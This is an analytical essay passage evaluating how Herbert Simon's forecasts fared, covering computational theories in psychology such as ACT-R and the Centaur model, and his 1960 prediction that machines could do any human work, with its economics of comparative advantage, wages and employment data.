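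A standard example is an experiment Anderson published in 1974. Participants learned sentences such as "The hippie is in the park". Each person and each place appeared in one, two or three sentences. Participants then saw test sentences and had to decide quickly whether they had studied each one. The more sentences they had learned about a person or place, the longer they took to decide.

In ACT-R, each concept in the test sentence activates the facts linked to it. It has a limited amount of activation to share, so a hippie who appears in three sentences gives less to each of them than one who appears in a single sentence. Facts with less activation take longer to retrieve. With the settings used in the ACT-R tutorial, the equations reduce to:

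time in seconds = 0.845 + 0.127 × √((p + 1) × (q + 1))

Here p is the number of studied sentences about the person and q the number about the place. The program adds 1 to each because it also links every concept to itself. The 0.845 seconds cover everything except retrieval, such as reading the sentence and pressing a key. These are some of the results for sentences that people had studied:

| Sentences about the person | Sentences about the place | People's average time | ACT-R's time |
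|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.11 s | 1.10 s |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 s | 1.23 s |
| 3 | 2 | 1.22 s | 1.29 s |
| 3 | 3 | 1.36 s | 1.35 s |

The largest error among the nine combinations is about 0.06 seconds, in the third row. That is a good fit, though the modelers chose the constants to suit this experiment. The use of the same memory equations in models of many other tasks is a better argument for ACT-R, because a theory invented for this experiment alone could have fitted the times just as well without predicting anything else.

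Soar and ACT-R are the kind of theory that Simon and Newell forecast, and more ambitious than anything they had in 1957. But a few architectures, however broad, do not make up most of psychology's theories. They also cover some parts of the mind much better than others. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, describe Kathleen Carley and Newell's list of what an artificial agent needs to stand in for a person in a social simulation. Carley and Newell reported that they had achieved everything on the list except social analysis, which meant giving the agent a model of the other agents and of the organization. Social psychologists needed this part most, because they mostly study how people understand and respond to each other.

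### Neural networks and Bayesian models

Many formal models that psychologists use today look nothing like the Logic Theorist. A neural network model, for example, consists of simple connected units and learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections. It has no if-then rules and often no symbols.

Neural networks should still count towards the forecast, because the printed wording is "computer programs", with no restriction on the kind. A network also does the task step by step, so a psychologist can compare its errors and learning speed with people's. Newell took a similarly broad view in 1973. He doubted Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard's theory that people rotate mental images continuously rather than in discrete steps, but he considered it as good an example of the information-processing approach as Chase and Simon's symbolic models.

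Bayesian models are harder to classify. They use probability theory to calculate what someone should conclude from the evidence. A Bayesian model of how a child learns the word "dog", for example, specifies how much each new example should change the child's confidence in each possible meaning. It usually doesn't specify the order in which the child considers the meanings, or what the child keeps in memory along the way. The computer only calculates the answer, as it might for an equation in physics. Such a model counts under a lenient reading of the forecast, since it is exact and runs on a computer, but a strict reading would also require it to describe the steps in the person's thinking.

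### What the journals contain

No one seems to have counted theories in the way the forecast requires, but two journal surveys come close enough to be useful. The first, Beller and Bender's *Theory, the Final Frontier* (2017), searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of all 2,046 articles that *Frontiers in Psychology* accepted in 2015, then checked what words such as "model" and "theory" meant in them.

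| What the article referred to | Articles | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis, law, mechanism, model, simulation or theory | 918 | 44.9% |
| A psychological theory, named or unnamed | 392 | 19.2% |
| A model of a psychological phenomenon or of data on one | 359 | 17.5% |
| A simulation of a psychological phenomenon | 15 | 0.7% |

The true figure for 2015 lies between 0.7 and 17.5 per cent, probably nearer 0.7. The higher figure is far too high because it includes statistical models, animal models and models described only in words. The lower one misses some articles that have a running program but call it a model, or mention it only in the main text.

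The forecast was about theories, but many articles contain none, so a fairer comparison leaves out the articles that made no theoretical reference. Of the remaining 918, 359 (39 per cent) referred to a model. Even if every one of those models were a program, they would fall short of "most".

The second survey, *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)* (McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues, 2021), covers eleven years of a leading journal that publishes work from all areas of the field. It looked closely at the 1,605 articles that used the word "theory" or "theories". Only 5.3 per cent of them relied mainly on something other than questionnaires, observed behavior or biological measurements, and that group includes new methods as well as computational modeling. The figure misses articles that used a model to explain an ordinary experiment, so it is also an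 underestimate.

In 1973, Newell asked where psychology would be if it went on in the same way for another thirty years. The survey by McPhetres and colleagues, which starts in 2009, suggests that his worry was justified. They found 359 different theories in the journal, most of which appeared in only one article. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell a faint signal from noise, came first with 27 mentions. Prospect theory, a mathematical theory of risky choices, came second with 21. Most of the others near the top of the list, such as attachment theory and social identity theory, are verbal. Psychologists had therefore adopted some exact theories, but the most popular of these were equations rather than programs.

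### Cognitive, social and clinical psychology

Cognitive psychologists came closest to fulfilling the forecast. Busemeyer says that over 80 per cent of articles in the major theoretical journals of cognitive science, including *Cognitive Science* and *Psychological Review*, involve cognitive modeling. He doesn't explain how he got the figure, and he was writing a textbook chapter to recommend modeling. The journals he lists also specialize in theory. Even so, half that share would be far higher than in any of the general journals.

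He also gives a good example of why formal models caught on there. Some psychologists thought people learn a category, such as poisonous mushrooms, by forming a prototype, an average of the examples they have seen. Others thought people just remember the examples. In experiments, people tested after a delay classified the prototype better than the examples they had studied, although they had never seen the prototype. The verbal argument that they must have stored an average turned out to be wrong when researchers wrote the second theory as a mathematical model and it predicted the same result. The prototype resembles many of the remembered examples, and the model adds up those similarities.

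Social psychologists started later. Cushman (2023), in *Computational Social Psychology*, writes that they are "increasingly relying" on formal tools to explain how people reason about others, make choices and interact. That describes a growing practice rather than a dominant one. *From work stress to disease* states that most theories in the social sciences are verbal. One example it gives is cognitive dissonance theory, which predicts that people change their attitudes when their attitudes and behavior conflict. The theory doesn't specify how fast attitudes change or whether the change levels off, and anyone turning it into a program would have to decide both.

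According to *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, research on psychotherapy relies on verbal theories of learning. Computational models can make these theories exact, for example by specifying how quickly a patient should learn that a feared situation is safe. Such models may be useful to therapists, but they are usually translations of theories that already existed in words.

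Some of the best-known verbal theories also satisfy the forecast's second clause. Alan Baddeley's theory of working memory includes a "phonological loop", in which people keep words in mind by silently repeating them. The loop is described as a store with limited capacity and a routine for refreshing it, which is very like a qualitative statement about a program. But the description leaves open details that a program would have to specify, such as how fast the words fade and in what order people repeat them. *To Be FAIR* reports that, depending on such details, the description is compatible with at least 144 versions of the loop.

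Theories like Baddeley's make it hard to score the forecast on the lenient reading. The sections of *Frontiers in Psychology* for cognition, cognitive science, language and perception published 43 per cent of the articles in Beller and Bender's survey. If every theory in those sections counted and none elsewhere did, the share would be under half, and cognitive research probably makes up more of this journal than of the field as a whole. Some theories of child development and education would count too, but many theories of language and perception would not. On this reading, the forecast has probably come true for cognitive psychology, though not for psychology as a whole.

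Psychologists have recently complained a good deal about this situation. In 2026 *Analyzing multidimensional formal dynamic models in psychology* described a "theory crisis" in which many theories of the same phenomenon exist side by side and almost none makes predictions exact enough to show which is right. Newell made much the same complaint in 1973.

### Centaur and whether prediction is explanation

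The most ambitious recent attempt at one program for many tasks is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They started with Llama 3.1, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does. They then trained it to predict people's choices in written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Each record described in plain English what a participant read, saw and chose. The training left the original parameters unchanged and adjusted a much smaller set of added ones.

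Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on participants whose records it had not been trained on. In almost every experiment, it predicted their choices better than the specialized models psychologists had built for that task. It also still predicted people's choices when the experiments were changed, as in a treasure-hunting game where flying carpets replaced the original spaceships and another game with three options instead of two.

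Centaur is in one respect what Newell wanted in 1973, a single program that takes the instructions for each experiment and does the task. But he also wanted the program's memory and control structure to be a theory of the human ones, and Centaur's came from a language model. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues showed how much this matters when they found that Centaur could recall as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, in which people usually manage about seven. EPAM, the 1961 program that learned lists of syllables, was far cruder, but its designers gave it a small immediate memory because people have one.

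Wei Liu and Nai Ding raised another doubt in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur often still predicted the choices people had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the records that let it predict the answers without understanding the task. That makes its success on the original experiments less impressive, although it predicted best with the real instructions.

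The best defense of Centaur is that accurate predictions can help people find an explanation. Binz and colleagues started with a simple theory of how people use expert ratings to choose between two products. To measure how much the theory had left to explain, they looked for choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the theory got wrong. They then revised the theory to cover those choices. The revised theory was still simple enough to understand and predicted about as well as Centaur.

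Centaur predicts behavior, but it is not a theory stated as a program, because nobody claims that people go through the steps inside it. Even if it counted, it would be one theory among hundreds.

### Simon's quibble over "most"

In his 1994 interview with Stewart, Simon counted the psychology forecast among the three of the four that had come true within ten years. He conceded only that "we could quibble about the word *most*", and said that psychologists widely accepted the General Problem Solver and several other programs.

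Without "most", the forecast requires only that some psychological theories take the form of programs, and some already did on the night of the speech. Simon had lowered the standard for the theorem and music forecasts in the same way. The wide acceptance of his programs doesn't show that most theories became programs either, since psychologists could have admired them all while writing nearly all their own theories in words.

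Simon made the forecast harder to meet in one way when he told Stewart that most psychological theories would "take the form of computer programs", omitting the clause about qualitative statements. That clause was his best defense, because far more theories describe the mind as a kind of program than exist as programs. He could have used it to argue in 1994 that the forecast had come true late for cognitive psychology. Without the clause, the share of theories that qualified was probably still below a tenth in 2015, and the slippage ratio by December 2026 is at least 6.9.

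## What Simon wrote about machines and work in 1960 and 1965

Simon made his best-known forecast without Newell. He wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The sentence was in print by 1960, though people usually date it to 1965. It appeared in a passage about which jobs people would still hold once machines could do everything.

### The sentence and its editions

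The sentence first appeared in Simon's 50-page book *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Libraries list the book as the third volume of the Ford Distinguished Lectures, and the passage sounds like a lecture. In the paragraph that Muehlhauser reprints, Simon says he has done "some armchair analysis" of the jobs people would hold in twenty years, but has no time to report it in detail.

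He probably meant an essay he published the same year, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which goes into detail. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes it at length. The essay appeared in *Management and Corporations 1985*, a volume for the tenth anniversary of Carnegie's business school. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote another chapter, *The Corporation in a Democratic Society* (1960). Simon's essay looks twenty-five years ahead, rather than twenty as in his lectures, to match the year in the volume's title.

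Simon's *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) placed the essay and the lectures together after a chapter on the long-range economic effects of automation. A revised edition, *The New Science of Management Decision* (1977), returned to the lectures' title.

| Text | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960) | Machines duplicate the brain's problem solving "within the next decade" | 1970 |
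| The same essay | Machines can fill every human function in organizations in "much less than twenty-five years" | Well before 1985 |
| *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960) | Machines can do any work a man can do "within twenty years" | 1980 |
| *The Shape of Automation* (1965) | The same sentence, still with "within twenty years" | 1985, if the twenty years start again |

Simon left "twenty" unchanged in 1965, although "fifteen" would have kept the original deadline. This suggests either that he reprinted the lectures without thinking about the date or that he still thought twenty years was about right. The fairer deadline for the original forecast is 1980, because reprinting a forecast shouldn't extend its deadline. But 1985 is a reasonable test of what he was willing to endorse in 1965. The choice makes little difference to the slippage ratio, since the five-year difference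 is a quarter of the twenty years he allowed.

The library record of the 1977 edition does not show whether the sentence is in the revised text. If it is, and "within twenty years" was left unchanged, anyone who read it as a new forecast would have expected such machines by 1997.

### The companion forecasts

In the essay, Simon based his forecasts on two developments. Programmers could now write complex information-processing programs, so computers would be able to take over more and more "thinking" and "deciding" tasks. Engineers were also rapidly automating factory and clerical work. He predicted that it would soon be technically possible for machines to take over "any and all human functions in organizations".

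He also expected that within the same period psychology would have "an extensive and empirically tested theory of human cognitive processes", including how thinking interacts with emotions, attitudes and values. This forecast is easier to satisfy than the 1957 one about psychology in that it requires one good theory instead of most theories in the field, but harder in that the theory must have passed its tests.

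The essay is more specific about the order in which machines would acquire human abilities. As Simon saw it, people had already lost their place as a source of power, and machines had taken over many simple, repetitive tasks for eye, brain and hand. People kept their greatest advantage in three things:

- using the brain as a flexible, general-purpose problem solver
- using the senses and hands flexibly
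- using the legs, on rough ground as well as smooth, to take the rest wherever it was needed

Simon thought that duplicating the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information was "not far off", and he would be surprised if it took more than ten years. "We are much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs," he wrote.

This order probably reflects his own work. By 1960 he had helped write programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles, but he had nothing comparable for seeing or walking. The order also makes his forecasts consistent with each other. If machines matched the brain by 1970 and could do any work by 1980, engineers would have about ten more years to develop the eyes, hands and legs. "Much less than twenty-five years" is vaguer, and may mean less than twenty.

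Simon also described an alternative to building artificial legs and eyes as good as human ones, which was to simplify the environment so that a machine needs less flexibility. Langlois illustrates this with the crossing of North America. Explorers relied on the flexibility of the human body to walk and climb, while the railroad companies laid tracks for a locomotive that would have been useless on open ground. So a machine may be able to do a job without the abilities a person uses for it. That makes the forecast easier to fulfill in factories and warehouses, which companies can rebuild around machines, but it helps much less with work such as repairing pipes in old houses.

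### Bookkeepers, stenographers and executives

Simon did not think that people would stop working when machines could do everything. A forecast that such machines would exist, he wrote, "says nothing of how we shall use them". To predict this, he relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it, even if another party is better at everything. The economist David Ricardo had worked it out in the early nineteenth century. For example, a manager who types faster than her secretary still leaves the typing to him if her advantage in managing is larger, because each hour she spent typing would be an hour she couldn't spend managing.

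Simon applied this to computers with invented figures:

| Task | Computer's speed compared with a person's | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for bookkeeping | 1,000 times | Mostly computers, so bookkeepers become a smaller share of employees |
| Taking dictation | 100 times | More often people, so stenographers become a larger share |
| Investment decisions | 100 times | Computers |
| Employee grievances | 10 times | Executives |

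Simon assumed that decisions would be equally good whether a person or a computer made them. In his example, an hour of computer time saves 100 hours of a stenographer's work if spent on dictation, but 1,000 hours of work if spent on bookkeeping. People therefore keep the jobs of taking dictation and handling grievances, although the computer is far faster at both.

For example, suppose an hour of computer time costs $200, and stenographers and bookkeepers both earn $1.50 an hour. If a computer can do an hour of a stenographer's work for $2 and an hour of a bookkeeper's work for 20 cents, the employer hires the stenographer and automates the bookkeeping. If computer time then falls to $100 an hour, the stenographer's work costs $1 by computer, and she loses her job too unless she accepts less than $1 an hour.

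Simon's argument from comparative advantage explains which jobs people will keep if they have jobs, but it doesn't guarantee that those jobs will pay well. In principle the stenographer can always find work at some wage, but that wage might be too low to live on. Simon needed another argument to show that automation would make workers better off, and he gave one in the first chapter of the 1965 book.

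The 1959 RAND paper *What have computers to do with management?* had already distinguished between what machines can do and what it pays to have them do. According to its abstract, as people solved the technical problems of programming, the choice between man and computer would depend less on what was feasible and more on the economic and other consequences.

### Horses and wages

Digitopoly's *An Old Result on Automation and Wages* (2019) works through the argument of the 1965 chapter. Simon begins with horses, which engines permanently replaced. He thought workers differed from horses in an important way. People bred horses to meet demand, so the number of horses fell when demand fell. The number of people does not depend on the demand for labor in that way, so the question is what happens to their wages.

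His model has a single good, which people can either consume or save and use as capital. Producing one unit takes some labor, *a*, and some capital, *b*. If the price of the good is 1, the wage is *w* and the interest rate is *r*, then competition makes the cost of a unit equal to its price:

w × a + (1 + r) × b = 1

An advance in technology lowers the cost of a unit below its price, so producers want to expand. They can get more capital at the same interest rate as long as savers are willing to supply it. But the number of workers is fixed, so producers compete for them and push up the wage until cost equals price again.

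Some made-up numbers show how this works. The wage is in units of the good:

| Technology | Labor (a) | Capital (b) | Interest rate | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 |
| A method that saves labor | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% | 1.13 |
| A method that saves capital | 0.5 | 0.4 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Automation that saves a lot of labor but needs more capital | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10% | 1.15 |
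| The same automation when capital becomes scarce | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18% | 0.87 |

The wage rises in the second, third and fourth rows, even though the automated method uses less than half as much labor per unit. This is why Simon could write that, with a constant interest rate, an advance in technology "can only produce a rising level of real wages". He also noted that workers can end up worse off if the new method needs so much capital that the interest rate rises sharply, as in the last row. Producers still use the automated method there because, at the going wage and 18 per cent interest, the old one would cost more.

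The economists Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning reached the same result independently and published it in 2019, in a more general form with several goods and types of worker. Digitopoly argues that Simon deserves the credit for the central idea. In a comment on the post, the economist Ben Moll writes that he and two colleagues had a project that "breaks this result" by assuming that savers supply more capital only at a higher interest rate, an exception Simon had allowed for.

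The model is less reassuring about the machines Simon himself forecast, because it assumes that producing the good always takes some labor. If machines could do any work, producers could use none. If a fully automatic method earned more than the going interest rate, savers would put their money into it, and a shortage of workers would never slow its expansion. The interest rate would then rise toward what the machines earned, which is the exception described earlier, and wages could fall. Simon's argument is a good answer to people who feared the automation of the 1960s, but it doesn't show that workers would gain from machines that could do any work.

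### The exchange with Heilbroner

The 1965 book came out during a public argument about automation. In 1964 a committee of intellectuals and activists, including the futurist Robert Theobald, had written to President Johnson that the economy no longer had a place for a growing number of workers, and had called for a guaranteed income. According to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020), a presidential commission rejected this view in 1966 after finding that automation was spreading much more slowly than the stories about it suggested.

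The economist Robert Heilbroner reviewed Simon's book in the *New York Review of Books* in March 1966 and complained that Simon gave no thought to where growth would lead. Simon expected the average family income to reach $28,000, in 1966 dollars, soon after 2000. Heilbroner pointed out that, on the same assumptions, it would be $112,000 by 2045 and $224,000 a century after he wrote. He doubted that people would go on wanting more, and expected that long before then "a ceiling will have been imposed on demand". *Automation Anxiety* (2013) quotes the passage.

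Simon (1966) replied in a letter to the editors. He agreed that workers had left farming and manufacturing, but said they had not left the labor market. After half a century of technical progress at nearly the current pace, unemployment was below 4 per cent and falling. He concluded that "economic institutions, not technology", determined the level of employment. He was also confident that people, given some warning, could find sensible ways to spend $112,000. He wrote that the economic problems of his own generation and the next would be problems of scarcity, and that people should save their worry for population, poverty, the bomb and their own neuroses rather than the "bogeyman of automation".

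Simon's evidence on employment was sound for the progress of those fifty years, when workers who lost one kind of job could find others that machines could not do. But he forecast that within twenty years no such jobs would be left. Low unemployment in 1966 is therefore weak evidence of what would happen once they were gone, unless comparative advantage kept people in work at decent wages.

In his letter, Simon forecast average incomes of $14,000 in 1986 and $28,000 in 2006, which is growth of about 3.5 per cent a year. This is healthy growth, but slower than one would expect if machines that could do any work arrived by 1980 or 1985 and spread through the economy. Either Simon thought these machines would be expensive and come into use slowly, or he had not connected his two forecasts.

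### What "any work" meant

Muehlhauser thinks people have exaggerated how bold the sentence was. He argues that, in context, it "isn't so clear" that Simon was forecasting anything like human-level machines, since Simon thought people would keep a comparative advantage in many areas. The rest of Simon's paragraph lists many of these areas. People would do best in jobs in rough surroundings, such as some manual work and operating earth-moving equipment. They would also keep some of the problem solving that follows no set procedure, and services that require people to deal with each other face to face. People would become "somewhat less involved" in an organization's daily work and somewhat more involved in maintaining the system that did it.

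Simon's paragraph separates what machines would be able to do from how employers would use them. In the sentence that begins "Technologically", he writes that machines would be able to do any work, with no exceptions. He turns to the jobs people would keep in the sentence that begins "Economically". Muehlhauser's doubt that Simon expected machines as capable as people is still understandable, because the future Simon describes is mild and his income forecasts are modest.

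In Simon's essay, stenographers keep their jobs although the computer is 100 times faster, and executives keep handling grievances although it is ten times faster. So when he predicted that people would keep a job, he did not necessarily think machines would be unable to do it. Langlois likewise writes that, for Simon, economics rather than any inherent limit of AI would decide how people and machines divided the work.

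The companion forecasts are hard to reconcile with a weaker reading. "Any and all human functions in organizations" is at least as sweeping as "any work that a man can do" within an organization, and the forecast about duplicating the brain's problem solving concerns general ability. Simon had already predicted in the 1957 speech that machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". He had used similar language for three years, so the sentence in the lectures was not a slip.

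Muehlhauser's doubt is more persuasive on a narrower point. Simon wrote "machines", in the plural. A thousand machines, each able to do only one job, would fulfill his forecast without any of them having anything like a human mind. People who discuss human-level AI today usually mean a single system that can learn almost any job. Simon may well have expected that too, given what he wrote about the brain, but his sentence does not imply it.

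Simon is therefore best read as predicting full technical capability, perhaps spread over many machines, but not mass unemployment. Employment statistics can't settle whether he was right, even if they showed that everyone still had a job in 1980 or that half the population had lost their jobs to machines.

The word "capable" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the machines would exist, or only that engineers would know how to build them if someone paid. Langlois argues that it is often economical to build machines that do one well-defined thing very well and leave the rest to people, so even a society that could build a machine for every job might not do so. He concludes that the long argument between Simon and critics such as Dreyfus was badly framed. He is right that economics influences which machines people build. But Simon said that machines could do any work within twenty years and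 Dreyfus said that digital computers could not, and we can't determine who was right from a theory of which machines are worth building. The first meaning of "capable" is more useful because the forecast is testable only if someone has to show that a machine can do the job. A prototype would be enough, even if it was expensive to run.

### The sentence without its paragraph

Later writers often quote the sentence alone. AGIRecord, an online tracker of predictions about AI, quotes it as "any work a man can do", omitting "that". It sets the deadline at 1985 and marks the forecast as wrong because "no general-purpose machine could perform arbitrary human work" by then. But Simon never said that one machine would do everything. The tracker also cites the 1965 book and leaves out the 1960 edition, which gives him five extra years. It attributes the sentence to early optimism about AI and doesn't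 mention comparative advantage.

The American Interest makes a more serious mistake by dating the sentence to 1956, which would move the deadline to 1976 and put the forecast before the speech to the operations researchers. It also quotes Simon immediately after the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned in 1950 that automatic machines would compete with workers as slave labor does and cause unemployment far worse than in the 1930s. The article presents Simon's sentence as an example of how that warning "was often repeated."

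Simon had predicted nearly the opposite. He agreed with Wiener that machines would be able to do the work, but he thought wages would rise and people would stay employed. In the debate the article describes, he sided with the presidential commission that dismissed the fear of mass unemployment. Heilbroner, who had read the whole book, attacked him for being too optimistic. Langlois, who quotes the 1960 essay in detail, thinks its forecasts about how people and machines would divide the work have held up remarkably well.

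## What machines could do by 1985 and can do in 2026

Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any work by 1980, or by 1985 if the twenty years start with the 1965 book. He also predicted that people would still have jobs, though a different mix of them. The technical prediction failed badly, while the economic one did much better, although not entirely for the reasons he gave.

### Machines in the early 1980s

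Some of the best evidence against the technical part comes from Simon. Staples (1983), in *Computer Intelligence*, reports a talk Simon gave in New York, after the first deadline and before the second. He still saw "no discernible limits" to what people could program computers to do, but he told anyone who worried about a world full of robots, "don't hold your breath." He thought a machine able to look around a room and count the people in it was at the frontier of robotics or beyond it. Robots also needed hands that were strong for their weight and could pick up eggs without breaking them.

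Factory robots in 1985 did narrow jobs. An article in The New York Review of Books describes how General Motors used its first ones for die casting, which involves pouring molten metal into a steel mold and removing the red-hot part. Robots suited this work because it came in batches. A company that made each product differently might have needed a new program every time, and one that made millions of identical parts did better with a faster machine built for that single task. Most robots could neither see nor think, but they could already have done much of the work of handling parts. People were usually cheaper, so the fact that workers still loaded machines in 1985 doesn't prove that robots couldn't have done it.

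Programs for expert thinking were further along. Simon described Caduceus, which diagnosed illnesses using medical knowledge from textbooks and clinicians. It generated possible diagnoses, requested tests to distinguish between them, and ruled some out as results came in. Simon thought it good enough for a doctor to consult on a difficult case, "if only to see if it has some different ideas". Chemists regularly used programs that planned how to manufacture a given molecule, and a maker of turbine blades was testing one that scheduled its orders.

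Offices had word processors and machines that could read printed text, mostly not connected to one another. Speech was harder for machines than print. Levy and Murnane (2004), in *The New Division of Labor*, describe an ice-maker repair in 2003 for which software took the customer's call, a job a person would have done in 1990. The software led the customer through a menu of possible faults and appointment times, but it couldn't yet recognize a spoken address. The repairman mistakenly blamed the missing street address on a call center in Costa Rica.

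In *How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), the economists Levy and Murnane give a simple account of what computers of that period could do. For a computer to replace a person in a task, someone has to put the information into a form the computer can use, and someone has to express the processing as rules. The rules may be logical, such as checking whether a credit card matches a reservation, or statistical, as when the mortgage company Fannie Mae used past loans to estimate how fourteen items on an application predict default.

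Many ordinary jobs failed both conditions. A truck driver turning left across traffic has to combine what he sees and hears with the feel of the brake pedal, and can't state the rules he follows. A janitor entering an unfamiliar room has to use what he knows about the size of chairs to interpret what he sees, because a chair four feet high and ten feet away forms the same image in his eye as one forty feet high and a hundred feet away. Twenty years after the later deadline, Levy and Murnane still gave driving and cleaning as examples of work that nobody could program.

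So the forecast had failed by 1985 even on a lenient reading. Machines couldn't do the jobs of truck drivers, janitors, waiters, plumbers, nurses and kindergarten teachers, who together made up a large part of the workforce.

In 1960 Simon expected people to go on operating earth-moving equipment because of comparative advantage, even though machines would be able to do it. By 1983 his explanation had changed. He said that a college professor was much easier to automate than a bulldozer operator, who kept his job because no machine could do it.

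### The jobs Simon expected people to have

Langlois sorts the jobs in Simon's 1960 essay into five kinds:

- work needing hand, eye and brain that was too small in scale or too costly to automate
- maintenance, including the prevention of breakdowns
- management, with less of it spent on direct supervision
- the design of products, processes and organizations
- personal service, which meant dealing with other people

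Langlois reads Simon as expecting people to move gradually down this list as automation proceeded. Levy and Murnane quote the essay's most easily checked prediction, that a larger share of workers would be in jobs involving face-to-face "personal service". Simon was confident of this but much less sure which jobs they would be, suggesting that "perhaps more of us will be salesmen". According to Levy and Murnane, he also expected employment to shift away from blue-collar and clerical work.

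US data fit most of this, although the best comparisons run past his deadline:

| Forecast | What happened in the United States | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers would not cause mass unemployment | Employment grew by 56 million, or 70 per cent, from 1969 to 1999 | Right |
| Blue-collar and clerical work would shrink as a share of jobs | From more than half in 1970 to less than 40 per cent by about 2004 | Right |
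| Clerical work would be shrinking by 1985 | About 18 per cent of the workforce in 1984 | Wrong at the deadline |
| More people would manage and design | Managers, professionals and technicians grew as a share | Right |
| More people would work face to face with others | Sales grew, as did teaching, medicine and several low-paid services | Mostly right |

The data say little about maintenance, because these broad categories count repairers among blue-collar workers.

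The clerical forecast is the clearest miss. Manthorpe's *The case of the disappearing secretary* puts the number of clerical and secretarial workers at about 18 million in 1984. Their share of the workforce had risen from about 15 per cent in 1960, although Simon had expected computers to take over office routines in those years. One reason is that cheaper paperwork led companies to do more of it. In *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, published a year after Simon's deadline, Hunt and Hunt (1986) found no good evidence that clerical work, then the country's largest occupational group, was about to shrink much. It did shrink afterwards, but later than Simon had expected.

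The secretary's job also shows a limit of his method. He had compared how fast a person and a computer could do the same task, such as taking dictation, but that comparison can't predict that a task will stop being needed. Levy and Murnane compare two descriptions of the job from a US government handbook. In the one from the late 1970s, most secretaries type and take shorthand; in the one from about 2003, they train new staff and do research on the internet. Shorthand had faded before computers could take dictation well, because managers who could type on their own screens had less to dictate.

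Simon's calm about factory work was justified. In *Effects of Programmable Automation on Employment* (1984), the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress, concluded that the change in employment from programmable machines would "not be precipitous". Its officials almost certainly did not expect machines to be able to do every kind of work by the following year.

Simon's forecast of more skilled jobs also compares well with official ones. In 1981 the Bureau of Labor Statistics predicted that professional, technical and managerial jobs would provide only 28 per cent of employment growth between 1978 and 1990. The Bureau's projections of that period consistently underestimated skilled occupations. Simon was forecasting over a much longer period, but he predicted a direction, which is easier to get right than a percentage.

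### How well the verdict of 2002 holds up

Langlois based his verdict that these predictions "hold up remarkably well" on the general pattern, not on employment statistics. The statistics mostly support him, except on the timing of the clerical decline. Levy and Murnane were even more impressed, writing that Simon's essay would have won any prize offered for foretelling the future. They found the essay only after largely finishing their own research, so they had not shaped their findings to agree with it.

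Levy and Murnane also quote the management writer Peter Drucker, who had similarly predicted in the 1950s that automation would require "tremendous numbers of highly skilled and highly trained men" rather than make labor superfluous. Unlike Drucker, Simon explained which jobs would grow and why.

The movement into services also had causes unrelated to thinking machines. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, which call the essay "remarkably prescient", describe two. Productivity has grown faster in farming and manufacturing than in services, so producing the same goods takes fewer people. And as people become richer, they spend more of their additional income on services. Both would have moved workers toward face-to-face jobs even if computers had achieved very little. The forecast's success is therefore weaker evidence for Simon's theory of computers and work than it first appears.

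The growth in employment also doesn't show whether Simon was right about comparative advantage. He argued that people would stay employed even when machines could do their jobs, but in 1985 most people still had jobs because machines couldn't do them. His reasoning did apply in a few places, such as factories where a robot could have moved the parts but a person cost less.

Levy and Murnane are a little generous to Simon on this point. They criticize the committee that warned President Johnson of mass unemployment in 1964 for assuming that computers would soon process information in every way people do. Simon made much the same technical mistake in the essay they admire, though his economics kept him from predicting mass unemployment. The MIT notes call the essay "a little too optimistic" about what computers would soon do, which understates the error, since Simon forecast that machines would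 be able to fill every job in an organization.

Simon's picture of rising wages also left out differences between workers. His model of automation and wages had only one kind of worker, so it could not show that some would gain much more than others. In 1979 the average thirty-year-old American man with a bachelor's degree earned 17 per cent more than one who had only finished high school. By 2004, according to Levy and Murnane, the gap was over 50 per cent. Good jobs and badly paid jobs had both multiplied, while lower-middle jobs had become scarcer.

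### Heilbroner's ceiling on demand

Simon called himself a technological radical but an economic conservative. In a 1966 review, Heilbroner attacked Simon's economic conservatism, writing that without a ceiling on demand, the economy would become a "collective vomitorium".

In Dissent's *The Automation Bogy*, Simon also answered Heilbroner and other alarmed writers. He mocked them for fearing both that people would have to eat until they vomited and that people would have no jobs and so no money for food, which can't both be true of the same people. The joke is less effective if the owners of the machines have everything and everyone else has nothing, but that worry is about how income is divided, not about a limit on demand.

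Simon's income forecasts, $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006 in 1966 dollars, allow a partial test. After adjusting for inflation, the average American family had an income of roughly $10,000 in 1986 and $12,000 in 2006, which was still below his forecast for 1986.

People had no trouble spending what they earned. The writer Daniel Akst, quoted in A Technology Job Is No Excuse, concludes that Simon was right about that and wrong about the numbers. That is fair as far as it goes, but Simon's error about the numbers weakens the evidence that he was right about spending. Heilbroner worried most about incomes of $112,000 or more, and average incomes have never come near that. The ordinary wish for larger houses and better medical care is enough to explain why demand did not run out at $12,000.

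### Professional work in 2025 and 2026

People had little reason to reopen the technical question for forty years after the second deadline, until language models appeared. These models still follow rules of a kind, but they learn them from enormous numbers of examples, so nobody has to be able to state them. This removed much of the second barrier Levy and Murnane had described. They had listed writing a convincing legal brief, along with the truck driver's left turn, as work whose rules people could not put into words.

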